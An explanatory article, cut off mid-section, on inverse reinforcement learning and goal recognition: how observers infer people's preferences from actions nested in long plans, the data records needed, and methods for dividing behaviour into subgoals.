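# Inferring human preferences from actions that are steps in longer plans

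## Why a single action says little about what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. An observer records a series of actions, assumes a rule for how people choose actions, and looks for preferences that would have led to the recorded actions under that rule. A preference here means something the person wants for its own sake, together with the trade-offs they would make to get it. Researchers usually write preferences as a reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number for how much the person values it. The problem is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns how to behave.

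Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace essentially the same problem to 1964, under the name inverse optimal control. Economists came to it separately and call their version dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, whose developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The developers learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

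Route choice is an easier case, though, because the observer knows the traveller's destination and only has to explain the choice of road. Even then, the observer can't tell from the trips why the traveller wanted to go there. Most individual actions are like a single turn on such a trip, except that the observer doesn't know the destination.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a writer who commits to writing an essay about AI. The writer chooses among subtasks, such as writing the introduction or reading more about how to elicit preferences, rather than considering every possible sequence of words as a chess program might consider moves. Writing the introduction involves choosing words, each word takes a series of keystrokes, and each keystroke takes a series of commands to the muscles of the arms and hands. This is a nested plan, in which the steps are themselves plans,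 down to single movements. The finished introduction is a subgoal, a state the writer pursues because it helps to reach a further one.

According to Russell, people behave this way because they lack the computing power to do otherwise. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible 5,000-word texts has about 21,500 digits, while the number of positions in the board game Go, by Russell's figure, has 171 digits. No brain can compare the texts one by one, so a person makes the large decision first and keeps to it unless something gives them reason to drop it.

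Russell describes a person as being, at any given point, in several deep and partly overlapping hierarchies of these commitments rather than in a single tree. The author who reads about preference elicitation may also be preparing next week's lecture and keeping a promise to a colleague. Russell argues from the nature of the computation and offers no experiments. He concludes that a machine "probably" needs to know a good deal about these hierarchies and how people use them to understand human actions.

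An end is something a person wants for itself, and a means is something they want only for what it leads to. Russell quotes Aristotle: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." The keystroke in the example is clearly a means. The essay is harder to classify. It might be a means to earning a fee or changing other researchers' minds, or it might be an end if the person simply likes writing essays. Russell formally treats human objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures. Each lottery assigns probabilities to whole courses the world might take, and a keystroke is a very small part of any such course.

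### How researchers model a choice

The standard description of behaviour starts with states and actions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the person is and what is on the screen. An action is what the person does next, and each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The reward function assigns numbers to states or actions.

Most actions are rewarded later, so the models score an action by its Q-value, which is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action in that state, if they choose as well as possible from then on. Later rewards usually count somewhat less. Pressing the letter "t" has almost no reward in itself, so its Q-value comes from the word, the introduction and the essay it helps produce, and from whatever the essay is for.

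An observer also needs a planning model, the assumed rule by which preferences and beliefs produce actions. The most common one is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action | state, R) = exp(β × Q of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

R is the reward function, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. When β is 0, they choose each action half the time.

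The randomness in a person's choices can be explained in two ways. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat β as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well, so a surprising action is a mistake. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from a person who always takes the best action, but whose values include passing inclinations that the observer cannot see. If those inclinations follow a certain bell-like distribution, the person's choices match softmax exactly. An observer who sees one odd action therefore can't tell from the formula whether it was a mistake or reflected a taste that the record doesn't contain.

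This form of softmax assumes that the person evaluates each action separately. It is a flat model, with no subgoals and no ready-made courses of action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, add these courses of action to reinforcement learning as "options", which an agent can choose as units. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a rule for acting while it runs, and a condition for stopping. In their example of opening a door, the option is available only where there is a door, its rule covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the same model can describe a person choosing among both single actions and longer courses of action. An option can also call on other options.

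### One step can serve many goals

Ramachandran and Amir turned IRL into a problem of probability. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), a degree of belief in each candidate reward function before seeing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) is proportional to P(R) × the product of P(action | state, R) over all the actions seen

Suppose someone leaves the house, and an observer thinks their goal is either to get to the office, with a prior probability of 0.7, or to get to the gym, with 0.3. Both require walking to the car, so the walk is equally probable under either goal. Multiplying both priors by the same number and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.7 and 0.3 again, so the observer learns nothing about which goal the walk served, even though it was deliberate.

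At the first junction the person turns left, which someone heading for the office would do with probability 0.9 and someone heading for the gym with probability 0.2. The probability that the person is heading for the office therefore rises from 0.7 to (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.91. A right turn would have lowered it to about 0.23. The walk to the car was equally likely under both plans, so all the evidence comes from the turn.

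Computer scientists face the same difficulty in the related problem of goal recognition, which is guessing an agent's destination or task from its first few moves. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) imagine an observer who may place one monitor on a map with two possible goals. The agent will very likely pass through a cell on the best path to both goals, but seeing it there wouldn't show which goal it is heading for. The monitor is better placed on a cell on the path to only one goal. If the agent doesn't appear there, it is probably heading for the other goal.

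*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a landmark as an action that anyone pursuing a goal must take at some point, whichever plan they follow. Some goal recognition programs count how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has already completed. A landmark shared by all the candidate goals raises every count equally, so it doesn't help identify the agent's goal, even though the goal requires it.

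*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this ambiguity in a given setting by its worst case distinctiveness, the longest stretch of an optimal path that an agent can cover before its goal becomes clear. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), a longer treatment of the idea, gives the example of an airport where passengers bound for different places walk the same way until they turn left or right. That shared walk takes a minute or two, but in a nested plan the goal can stay unclear for years, since earning a salary is a step towards nearly anything that money buys.

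Observers tend to settle on a goal too soon. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, compared goal-recognition programs on simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts. While the path still fitted several destinations, existing programs of two common types settled on one or became overconfident. One type was a classifier, and Anschel and Keren attribute its errors to training that pushes all the probability onto the labelled goal even when the observations support more than one. Their own method reconstructs the path separately for each candidate goal, and it kept the other goals under consideration through the shared part of the path. They add that committing early is wrong even if the guess turns out to be right, because the observations so far didn't justify it. The observer in these tests had a short, complete list of possible destinations, which nobody has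 for what people want out of life.

Bayes' rule can produce the same overconfidence if the planning model is flat. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of the actions, which is valid only if each choice depends on the current state and not on what came before. That condition fails when a person follows options because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, the next action then depends on the option already under way as well as on the state. Suppose the person in the car decides once, at the first junction, and makes the next two turns out of habit. A flat model that gives each of the three turns a probability of 0.9 if the person is going to the office and 0.2 if not counts that one decision three times. It puts the probability of the office at 0.995, when counting the decision once would give 0.91.

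The two-goal calculation leaves out overlapping hierarchies, in which one action can serve several goals. In that calculation, the office and the gym were alternatives, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. The author reading about preference elicitation, however, is reading for both an essay and a lecture. The observer therefore needs to consider reward functions that value both, and seeing the author read does little to distinguish these from reward functions that value only one.

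A step that fits several goals is hardest to interpret when the agent might value a state either for itself or as a way to reach another. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example with four states, in which the agent keeps returning to one state, called the hub here. From the hub, its preferred action keeps it there with probability 0.4 and sends it to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The agent may value the hub, but a high reward at either of the other two states would also explain the behaviour, because the agent reaches them through the hub. Similarly, someone who goes to the office every day may value being there or something that going there makes possible.

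### Many different steps can lead to one goal

People with the same goal could also take different actions. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who has decided to travel to a distant city and still has to choose whether to fly or drive, whether to take a taxi or arrange a ride, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift a telephone receiver. Failing to see a particular step is therefore weak evidence against the goal. Seeing one is hard to weigh as evidence, since its probability depends on how many alternatives the traveller had and how the traveller grouped them.

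The grouping matters more than one might expect. Suppose goal A, with a prior of 0.7, is a meeting in the distant city, which the person can reach equally well by any of nine flights or by car. Goal B, with a prior of 0.3, is a visit to a friend who lives closer, for which the person would drive with probability 0.2. The observer sees the person set off by car.

In a flat model, the person picks among ten equally likely alternatives under A, so driving has a probability of 0.1. Observing it lowers the probability of the meeting from 0.7 to about 0.54. In a nested model, the person first decides between flying and driving, with equal probability, and would choose a particular flight only after deciding to fly. Driving then has a probability of 0.5 under A, and observing it raises the probability of the meeting to about 0.85. The priors and the observation are the same in both models, but driving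 is evidence against the meeting in the first and for it in the second because the models differ in what they count as one choice.

Options therefore matter for inferring preferences, as well as being convenient for programmers. An observer who is wrong about which sequences of actions a person chooses as a unit can read evidence for a goal as evidence against it, even when the observer has the person's values exactly right.

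### The plan may be a poor one

The people in the examples so far have known what they were doing. Russell gives the example of a chess player who does not. The player loses, which means that at some point they made a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that saw the move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

Assuming that players who want to win never blunder has a drastic effect on what an observer infers. Suppose the observer starts out 99% sure that a player wants to win. The assumption gives a blunder probability zero under that hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule, a single blunder makes the observer certain that the player wanted to lose.

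Softmax choice reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the player wants to lose, and gives a blunder a probability of 0.02 if the player wants to win and 0.5 if the player wants to lose. One blunder raises the probability that the player wants to lose to about 20%, and a second raises it to about 86%. Weak players make several blunders in a game, often for a single reason, such as a habit of not looking at the opponent's replies. Softmax treats these blunders as independent errors, which would be very unlikely for a player who wants to win, so it ends up close to the conclusion that Russell warned about. A lower β would help in this game, but it would also make the good moves less informative, and the model still wouldn't represent the habit.

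Ordinary tasks have the same problem. Older methods for recognising nested tasks accept a goal only if every observed action fits into some plan for it, so they would rule out making soup if the cook opened the wrong drawer along the way. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) instead gives each goal a probability and allows for some actions that don't fit. This lets an observer keep soup as a possible goal, but it doesn't explain why the cook opened that drawer. The observer needs that explanation when the action comes from a bad plan rather than a slip of the hand. For example, a person who takes a slow road because they believe the fast one is closed reveals something about their beliefs and very little about whether they like slow roads.

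Russell concludes from the chess game that the machine has to take humans' actual cognitive mechanisms into account. In the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he calls this "inverting human cognition" and assigns it jointly to AI, cognitive science and psychology.

The difficulties above set the order of work for inferring a person's ends from a record of small actions. The observer first needs a record long enough to reach the points where plans diverge, and then has to divide it into the tasks and subgoals the person was pursuing. Next, the observer needs a model of how people plan, including how they plan badly, to compute which preferences would have produced the record. The observer then has to check how errors in the model could affect the result, especially because no amount of behaviour alone can determine a person's preferences. The last step is to separate ends from means, and the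 observer will probably need the person's help to do it.

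## Collecting a record long enough to show the plan

In the earlier example of the office and the gym, the driver's left turn revealed the destination within minutes. Someone who reads course notes every evening may not reveal their goal for a year, until they take an exam, apply for a job or keep reading after the course has ended. A record that stops before then can hold thousands of actions and still give an observer little idea of their purpose.

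Steinhardt and Evans discussed this problem in a 2017 essay on how IRL goes wrong when its assumptions about people are false. IRL programs normally start from a list of situations, each paired with what the person did in it. A car's sensors can supply that list when someone parks, but a video of two pilots flying a plane can't, because the frames skip forward in time and an action may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. Someone also has to decide what counts as an action. If an attacker hits one of the pilots and the pilot hits back by reflex, it isn't obvious that the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but anyone who labels the video with standard software is already assuming an answer.

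The observer also needs to know what else the person could have done and what the person knew at the time. Interpreting even a single choice requires all of this. To see a plan, the observer needs to follow the same person through several stages, including the one where the plan brings the intended benefit.

### Following one person or glimpsing many

Econometricians distinguish panel data, which follow the same people over time, from repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Steinhardt and Evans expect IRL researchers to have far more cross-sectional data than panel data. Internet services already log short visits by huge numbers of people, but hardly anyone tracks one person exhaustively for months, offline as well as online.

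They illustrate the difference with election polls, most of which sample new people each time. Suppose Hillary Clinton gives a speech and her support rises by 2 points. These polls can't distinguish between 2% of voters switching to her from Donald Trump and 6% switching to her while 4% switch away.

Samples of different people can't always show whether an action is a step in a plan. Suppose an observer takes a fresh sample of young adults every month, and always finds a third of them reading course notes, a third applying for internships and a third working as interns. They might all have the same plan, with four months for each step and different starting dates. Or there might be three kinds of people, each doing one thing all year. The monthly figures would be the same either way, however many people the observer sampled. But the readers in the first case are working toward an internship,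 while those in the second never get one, so they must be reading for some other reason, perhaps because they like it. The observer could tell the two cases apart by going back to the same people four months later, since all the readers would have moved on in the first case and none in the second.

Background details such as age can help. If most of the readers are 20 and most of the interns are 22, it looks more likely that they are following the same sequence, though the interns could also belong to an age group that skipped the reading. Steinhardt and Evans think it unclear whether such details would be enough in general. An observer could also follow many people for a few months each and combine the records, using one person's to see the move from reading to applying and another's to see the move from applying to an internship. This takes much less time than following anyone for years,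 but it assumes that these people share a plan, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

Rohin Shah, who republished the essay in a series on learning human values, adds that short records wouldn't matter if the observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, which is the person's entire policy. The policy would include how the student would react to a cancelled exam or a shortcut to the internship, while a real record covers only the situations that came up.

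### The missing exam

Some companies do hold years of data about the same people, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that these logs cover only what people do online. A student might read course notes and Wikipedia online most days, and the log would probably include nearly all of that reading. It would be much less likely to include the final exam, the pass mark and the internship that followed, except perhaps in a few emails that would make up a tiny part of the log.

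An observer with this log sees a lot of effort and no result. The simplest explanation is that the student reads for pleasure. Another year of the same log wouldn't correct the mistake, because the log's length isn't why the exam is missing. Online logs also underrepresent people who seldom use computers, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone could learn much from them about preferences for physical activities.

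### Ninety-nine days of dull work

Even a complete record can mislead an observer who judges models by how well they predict. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal and a perfectly accurate account of how the task leads to it predicts all 100, but small errors in that account could easily bring its accuracy below 99%.

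The following example uses invented probabilities to show how small the errors can be. The enjoyment model gives dull work a probability of 0.99 on each of the 99 days, and gives what happens on day 100 a probability of 0.01. The goal model has the right goal but an imprecise description of the person's routine, so it gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 0.94. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a total closer to zero means better prediction.

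| Model | Days 1 to 99 | Day 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dull work | 99 × ln 0.99 = −0.99 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | −5.60 |
| Wants the result | 99 × ln 0.94 = −6.13 | ln 0.94 = −0.06 | −6.19 |

An observer who started out undecided would now give the wrong model a probability of about 64%. The two models would be equally probable at about 0.946 a day, so at 0.95 the observer would have favored the goal model.

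More data of the same kind makes the inference worse. Each 100-day stretch favours the enjoyment model by a factor of 1.8, so ten such stretches would favour it by about 350 to 1. A record that ends too early also makes the inference worse. On the evening of day 99, the odds are about 170 to 1 in favour of enjoyment, and day 100 cuts them by a factor of 94.

The goal model also has to be more accurate when the plan is longer. Suppose the enjoyment model predicts one exceptional day per plan, whatever its length. To match the enjoyment model, the goal model must assign each day's action a probability of about 0.72 on a ten-day plan, but 0.992 on a 1,000-day plan. This agrees with Steinhardt and Evans's warning that the problem may grow with the time a goal takes.

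They suggest that researchers might identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrate on getting those right. In the illustration, that means day 100, which taken alone favours the goal model by 94 to 1. The other days are like the walk to the car in the earlier example. If both models learned the person's routine equally well, those days would cancel out and the comparison would depend on day 100. But an observer needs some idea of the goal to know which day matters.

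### Does the right goal predict the details better?

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Unlike someone who reads for fun, someone studying for an exam goes back over weak topics, does past papers and skips interesting chapters that aren't on the syllabus. A model with the right goal could predict these details, and over 99 days its correct predictions might easily outweigh its errors.

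Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but answer it with a case from language modelling, where programs predict the next word of a text. Linguists hold that sentences are built like trees, with phrases inside phrases, so a model that represents the tree ought to predict better than one that treats the text as a plain sequence of words. As of 2017, however, the sequence models predicted better, or at least nobody had adopted the tree models in practice. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the tree matters only in uncommon cases, where one word depends on another far away, so getting those cases right adds little to the score. Representing plans might likewise improve prediction only slightly.

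Large language models have since changed what this example supports. They outperform the simple models, though still without hand-built structure such as parse trees. A model that uses only the last three words can't determine whether "the keys to the cabinet in the hall" takes "is" or "are", but large language models rarely get this wrong. They learned to handle such cases from next-word prediction alone. With enough text and a big enough network, training for predictive accuracy did produce a grasp of distant connections, which favours the objection.

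It is less clear that the same would happen with plans. Sentences take seconds and the training text contains billions of finished ones, but a person finishes very few degrees or careers, and a record of a few weeks may not contain the end of any. Even if a network learned to use someone's long-term goals for prediction, it might not represent them in a form that an observer could read as a reward function.

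In the closest test so far, *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used phone data to train a separate model for each of 20 people. Each model predicted the person's next eight actions from the previous sixteen and from notes on their earlier behaviour. A language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did next. The average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best existing method. In a test on five of the users, the score fell to 0.32 when the model couldn't look up earlier notes, so a longer history helps.

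But an action in this data lasts about 15 seconds on average, so eight of them take about two minutes. A model could be wrong about everything a person wants from the next year without lowering its score. The objection could therefore still be right about long-term goals, but these scores can't show that it is. Only 17.1% of the predicted sequences scored 0.5 or more. The paper also acknowledges that good predictions of a habitual procrastinator might just help them procrastinate.

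### The records researchers have now

Much of the recent work uses continuous screenshots. Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a program that captures the screen when someone types or clicks. One AI model describes what is on the screen, and another writes statements about the person, for example that they are going to a friend's wedding and may need to rent a suit. Each statement has a confidence score, which the program revises as more screenshots come in. The result is called a "general user model" because it isn't tied to a single app.

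In a first study, 18 people gave the program their last 200 emails and judged about 76% of the sampled statements accurate. In a second, five people ran it on their computers for five days, and the figure was 79%. The program's confidence scores did less well. The researchers measured them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where zero is perfect. The email study scored 0.17 and the screen study 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the screen study's confidence scores were worse than a constant guess, mostly because they were too low. Many of the statements were about people's jobs and current activities, and knowing that someone works in civil engineering doesn't reveal what they want from the work.

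Other groups have collected comparable records. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) and *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) observed computer use for a week. *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used cameras that record from the wearer's viewpoint.

| Record | People | Span | Material |
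|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues, user models | 5 | 5 days | Computer screen |
| Sapkota and colleagues | 14 | 7 days | Laptop screen, typically about 3 hours each |
| Shao and colleagues | 10 | 7 days | Computer screen |
| Shaikh and colleagues, next actions | 20 | 28 days | Phone screen, about 92 hours each |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 20 to 120 days | Video, about 15 hours each |
| Meng and colleagues | 1 | 126 days | Video, gaze and sound, 795.5 hours |

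None of these records follows many people closely for a long time. The one that comes closest to showing a whole plan covers a single volunteer, who wore camera glasses for about 39.5% of their waking hours. At the other extreme, Meng and colleagues cite a collection that covers 931 people but averages under four hours per person, which is close to a cross-section.

Longer records exist, but they are sparser. One lifelog covers one person for 547 days, with an image every 30 seconds. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses personal photo archives that go back several years, with notes by their owners. Photos probably have the opposite fault to online logs, since people photograph a graduation but not the studying that led to it.

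The screen records miss whatever happens elsewhere. One of the five participants in the user-model study regretted that the program couldn't see their phone, and the paper calls the screen "a narrow proxy for context". Sapkota and colleagues found that the goals their program inferred leaned towards work, probably because people used their laptops more for work than for personal matters. Other sensors could fill some of the gaps. Stanford HAI's *What Your Phone Knows Could Help Scientists Understand Your Health* describes a new open-source Android platform that lets health researchers study phone data, including location, steps, sleep and screenshots. Location data might at least show that the student went to the exam hall.

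Privacy is a large part of why these records are so short and cover so few people. The ethics board limited the five-day study to five participants, all of them acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances. One said they would never have installed the program for a stranger. The program had a filter meant to block anything the user wouldn't expect to share, but participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations, including some that named their friends. Over time, though, some participants forgot the program was running, and several offered it more data once they saw its suggestions improve.

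Shao and colleagues went furthest to protect their participants. Their program ran on each person's own computer, and the researchers received only ratings of its suggestions, dismissals and requests for help. They therefore couldn't check what the program had inferred about participants against what those people had done, and had to use a week of one author's data to examine what it learned. They also warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance.

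### What to check before using a record

Someone who wants to use one of these records to work out why a student reads every evening should check several things first.

- How long is the record compared with the plan? If 100-day plans follow one another without a break, a week has a 7% chance of including a final day, and four weeks have a 28% chance. For a four-year degree, the chance for a week is about 1 in 200.
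- Could the recorder have been running at the payoff? The volunteer in the study by Meng and colleagues stopped recording to charge the glasses and during activities where they couldn't wear them, and 18 of the 126 days have no recording at all. Gaps for charging may be harmless, but an exam room that bans cameras removes the very event the observer needs.
- What did the collectors throw away? Chen and colleagues cut prolonged stationary footage and "overly monotonous activities", which makes sense for a test of video memory. Applied to the 99 dull days, it could leave only day 100. They also blurred private documents and screens, which may hide what a student is studying.
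- Did the person do it, or did it merely reach them? One participant's general user model treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests.
- Who described the actions, and at what level? Meng and colleagues had an AI model group events into five levels, but events at the highest level last only about 39 minutes on average, far short of a course or a career. Descriptions can also contain the answer. "Revising for the exam" already includes a guess about the goal, and an observer who treats it as an observation counts that guess as evidence. Sapkota and colleagues avoid this at the lowest level of their records, which covers only what happened on the screen and makes no claim about why.
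- Can the person be asked? Sapkota and colleagues describe someone researching a move to another city, who might want a stable home for a growing family or might want to leave a place where they no longer belong. They argue that more data can't always settle such a question, and the person may be the only one who can.

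## Dividing behaviour into tasks and subgoals

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens of 48 hired workers doing office tasks and counted an average of 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions per session. Merging repeated keypresses and scrolls reduced the average to 981, still too many to interpret one at a time. An observer therefore has to group the actions into pieces that each served one subgoal, then work out which pieces belonged to the same task.

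### Matching actions to a library of plans

The earliest programs relied on a library of plans that their designers wrote in advance. In 1986, Henry Kautz and James Allen defined plan recognition as finding the smallest set of plans that accounts for everything the observer saw. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives an example in which the possible plans are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If someone gets a gun, they are either hunting or robbing a bank. If they then go to a bank, robbery explains both actions, while the innocent explanation requires two plans, hunting and cashing a cheque. The program chooses the explanation with the fewest plans, so it infers that the person is robbing the bank. Kautz grants that a probabilistic method would have the advantage that it could account for some plans being more common than others.

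In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013) model how people carry out plans. A person takes on one or more plans, which give them a set of possible next steps, and repeatedly picks one from the set. Steps from different plans can therefore interleave, and the absence of a step is evidence against any plan that requires it. In their example, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator, either to get more power or to make oxygen. Only the oxygen plan also requires starting the oxygen generator. Suppose the two plans were equally likely at first, and the operator always has one other job waiting and picks the next step at random. If the operator then takes three more actions without starting the oxygen generator, the power plan becomes eight times as likely as the oxygen plan.

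In the model, one action can also serve two plans, and people can do things for their own sake. For example, operators with nothing else to do often glance at the temperature without meaning to change it. Goldman and colleagues think it was a mistake for earlier programs to divide actions strictly into those people do for their own sake and those that only serve something else.

But the designer still has to supply the library of plans. Kautz limits his theory to stereotyped behaviour because the program can't recognise a plan that isn't in the library. No one has a complete library for ordinary life, so an observer needs a way to learn subgoals from the behaviour itself.

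### Learning subgoals from repeated trips

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) describes a model that does this in a small imaginary warehouse. The warehouse has nine items in three rows, and three destinations. Each job has one destination and one or more lists of items to deliver there. Each list has at most one item from each row. On each trip the worker follows one of the lists, and may pick up extra items if they add no steps. The observer sees the worker's path but not the list, so a path that passes an item doesn't prove that the worker came for it.

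The model treats the items on a list as subgoals that the worker reaches in order, much like the options that Sutton and colleagues added to reinforcement learning. Given a list, it cuts the path at the points where the worker reaches each item. Within each piece, it uses softmax choice to score every step as a move towards the current subgoal:

P(path | list) = the product of P(step | position, current subgoal) over all the steps

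If the path misses an item on the list or reaches the items in the wrong order, the probability is zero.

The observer doesn't know how many lists a job has, so the model needs a prior that allows for any number. Nakahashi and colleagues use the Chinese restaurant process, which compares the paths to customers choosing tables. A new path is more likely to join a list that already accounts for many paths, but it always has some chance of starting a new one, set by a parameter, α. With α = 0.015, the value they used, if seven paths share a list, the eighth starts a new one with a prior probability of 0.015 ÷ 7.015, or about 1 in 470. The model therefore adds a list only when the paths provide good evidence for it.

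Nobody can try every way of dividing the paths among lists, except in tiny cases, so the program samples them by a method called Gibbs sampling:

1. It gives each path a list of its own, picking at random but favouring lists that explain the path well.
2. It takes each path in turn and reassigns it. The weight for joining an existing list is the number of other paths on that list times the probability of this path under it. The weight for starting a new list is α times the path's average probability over all possible lists.
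3. It redraws each list, favouring those that explain all the paths now assigned to it.
4. It notes which lists are in use and returns to step 2.

The researchers ran 5,000 rounds, with 1,000 rounds of warm-up. The model's probability that the job includes a given list is the share of rounds in which that list appears. Nine items in three rows allow only 63 different lists, so the program can compute the average in step 2 exactly. A larger setting would need an approximation.

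*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier method that also divided a path into subgoals and used the data to determine how many there were, but it worked on one path at a time. Comparing several paths gives an observer evidence that a single path can't provide.

### Detours and repeated coincidences

A detour is the easier kind of evidence to see. If a worker goes out of their way to reach an item, the route makes little sense unless they wanted the item. In the warehouse model, a step in the wrong direction adds two moves, each with a penalty of 2 points. With β at 6, as in the main experiment, softmax makes that step about 26 billion times less likely than a step in the right direction, so one detour is almost conclusive evidence that the worker wanted the item.

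That factor depends heavily on how reliable the observer thinks the worker is. It falls to about 3,000 when β is 2, the value the researchers used in a later simulation. Real people also take a longer route because they are lost or misinformed.

The other kind of evidence is a repeated coincidence. Suppose a worker has three equally short routes, and one of them passes item 5. A worker who doesn't need item 5 would pass it by chance on one trip in three, so one such trip is weak evidence. The chance of passing it on all eight of eight trips is (1/3)⁸, or 1 in 6,561, whereas a worker who needs the item passes it every time. If the prior odds that item 5 was on the list were 1 to 100, they are about 66 to 1 after the eight trips. They were still slightly below 1 to 1 after the fourth trip and rose above it after the fifth.

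None of these trips includes a wasted step, so an observer who looked only for inefficiency would miss this evidence. The evidence also depends much less on β, because it comes from a choice among equally good routes. An item that lies on every route provides no evidence, just as the walk to the car provided none in the earlier example.

The calculation assumes that the worker chooses a route anew on each trip. If they settled on one aisle on their first day, the eight trips reflect only one choice, like the driver's habitual turns in the earlier example, and the odds rise only to 3 to 100. An observer could learn more from days when the worker starts somewhere else and still passes the item.

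### Comparing the model with people

To test whether people infer subgoals in the same way, Nakahashi and colleagues recruited 29 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the warehouse rules, then saw 22 jobs with eight paths each. They decided how many lists each job had and which items were on them. The researchers compared the share of participants who chose each list with its probability under the model and under three simpler models.

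| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Considers all eight paths together and allows several lists | 0.973 |
| Independent | Scores paths in the same way, but considers each one separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Assumes that the worker came for every item on the path | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Scores a list by the share of paths that contain it | 0.267 |

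The independent model differs from the full one only in treating each path separately, so the gap between 0.644 and 0.973 shows how much the participants relied on comparing paths. In one job, every path included item 5 along with other items, and the workers took detours to reach it. The participants and the full model concluded that the list contained only item 5, while the simpler models added unnecessary lists. In another job, all eight paths were efficient routes to the destination, so there were no detours to use as evidence. The participants and the full model still found the two correct lists, one with only item 1 and the other with only item 3.

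These correlations measure agreement with people, who could share the model's mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers used a simulation to test whether the inferred lists were useful. A simulated helper watched complete trips to learn the lists, then watched the start of a new trip and decided which item to fetch for the worker. Each delivery earned 100 points, minus 2 for every action. After only a few example trips, a helper using the full model scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists. Helpers using the simpler models were less useful, and their scores varied more between runs. The worker was also a program and always took the best route for its list, so the result doesn't show how the helper would cope with someone who gets lost or changes their mind.

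Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios "extremely simplistic" compared with real behaviour. They point out that their prior ignores efficiency, although people presumably prefer subgoals that take less effort to reach. The observer also knows every item that could be a subgoal, which is a smaller version of the library problem.

The workers are also points on a grid, with no bodies. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in a wheelchair, whose route depends on the terrain in a way that a point's does not. A model that ignores the body could treat the longer route by the ramp as a detour and infer that the person wanted something on the ramp. The paper's model simulates the body, the objects it moves and gravity, and treats plans that take less energy as more likely. It closely matched people's judgements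 about how others build block structures and cross obstacle courses. But when people had to infer a builder's goal, they chose between two that the researchers gave them.

### Untangling work at a computer

Someone at a computer may be answering email about one project while a program runs for another, and a click at a certain point on the screen could belong to either. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use language models to work out which actions belong to which task, without a library of plans or a given set of tasks. Their method, Task Model Induction, takes a recording of screenshots, clicks and keypresses as input.

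The program first works out what each event did. A model that can read images compares the screenshots from before and after a click and describes the change, for example that the click brought a certain application to the front. The model is instructed to rely on what is visible and not to invent "hidden motivations".

The program then groups the events at two levels. A semantic action is a sequence of events that makes one meaningful change, such as rewording a consent form. The program finds these by working backwards through the recording, since an observer often can't tell that an edit is finished until they see what comes next. An activity is a sequence of semantic actions with one local objective, such as submitting a request for a change. The program finds activities by working forwards, because an observer usually recognises that someone has taken up a new objective from what they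 were doing just before.

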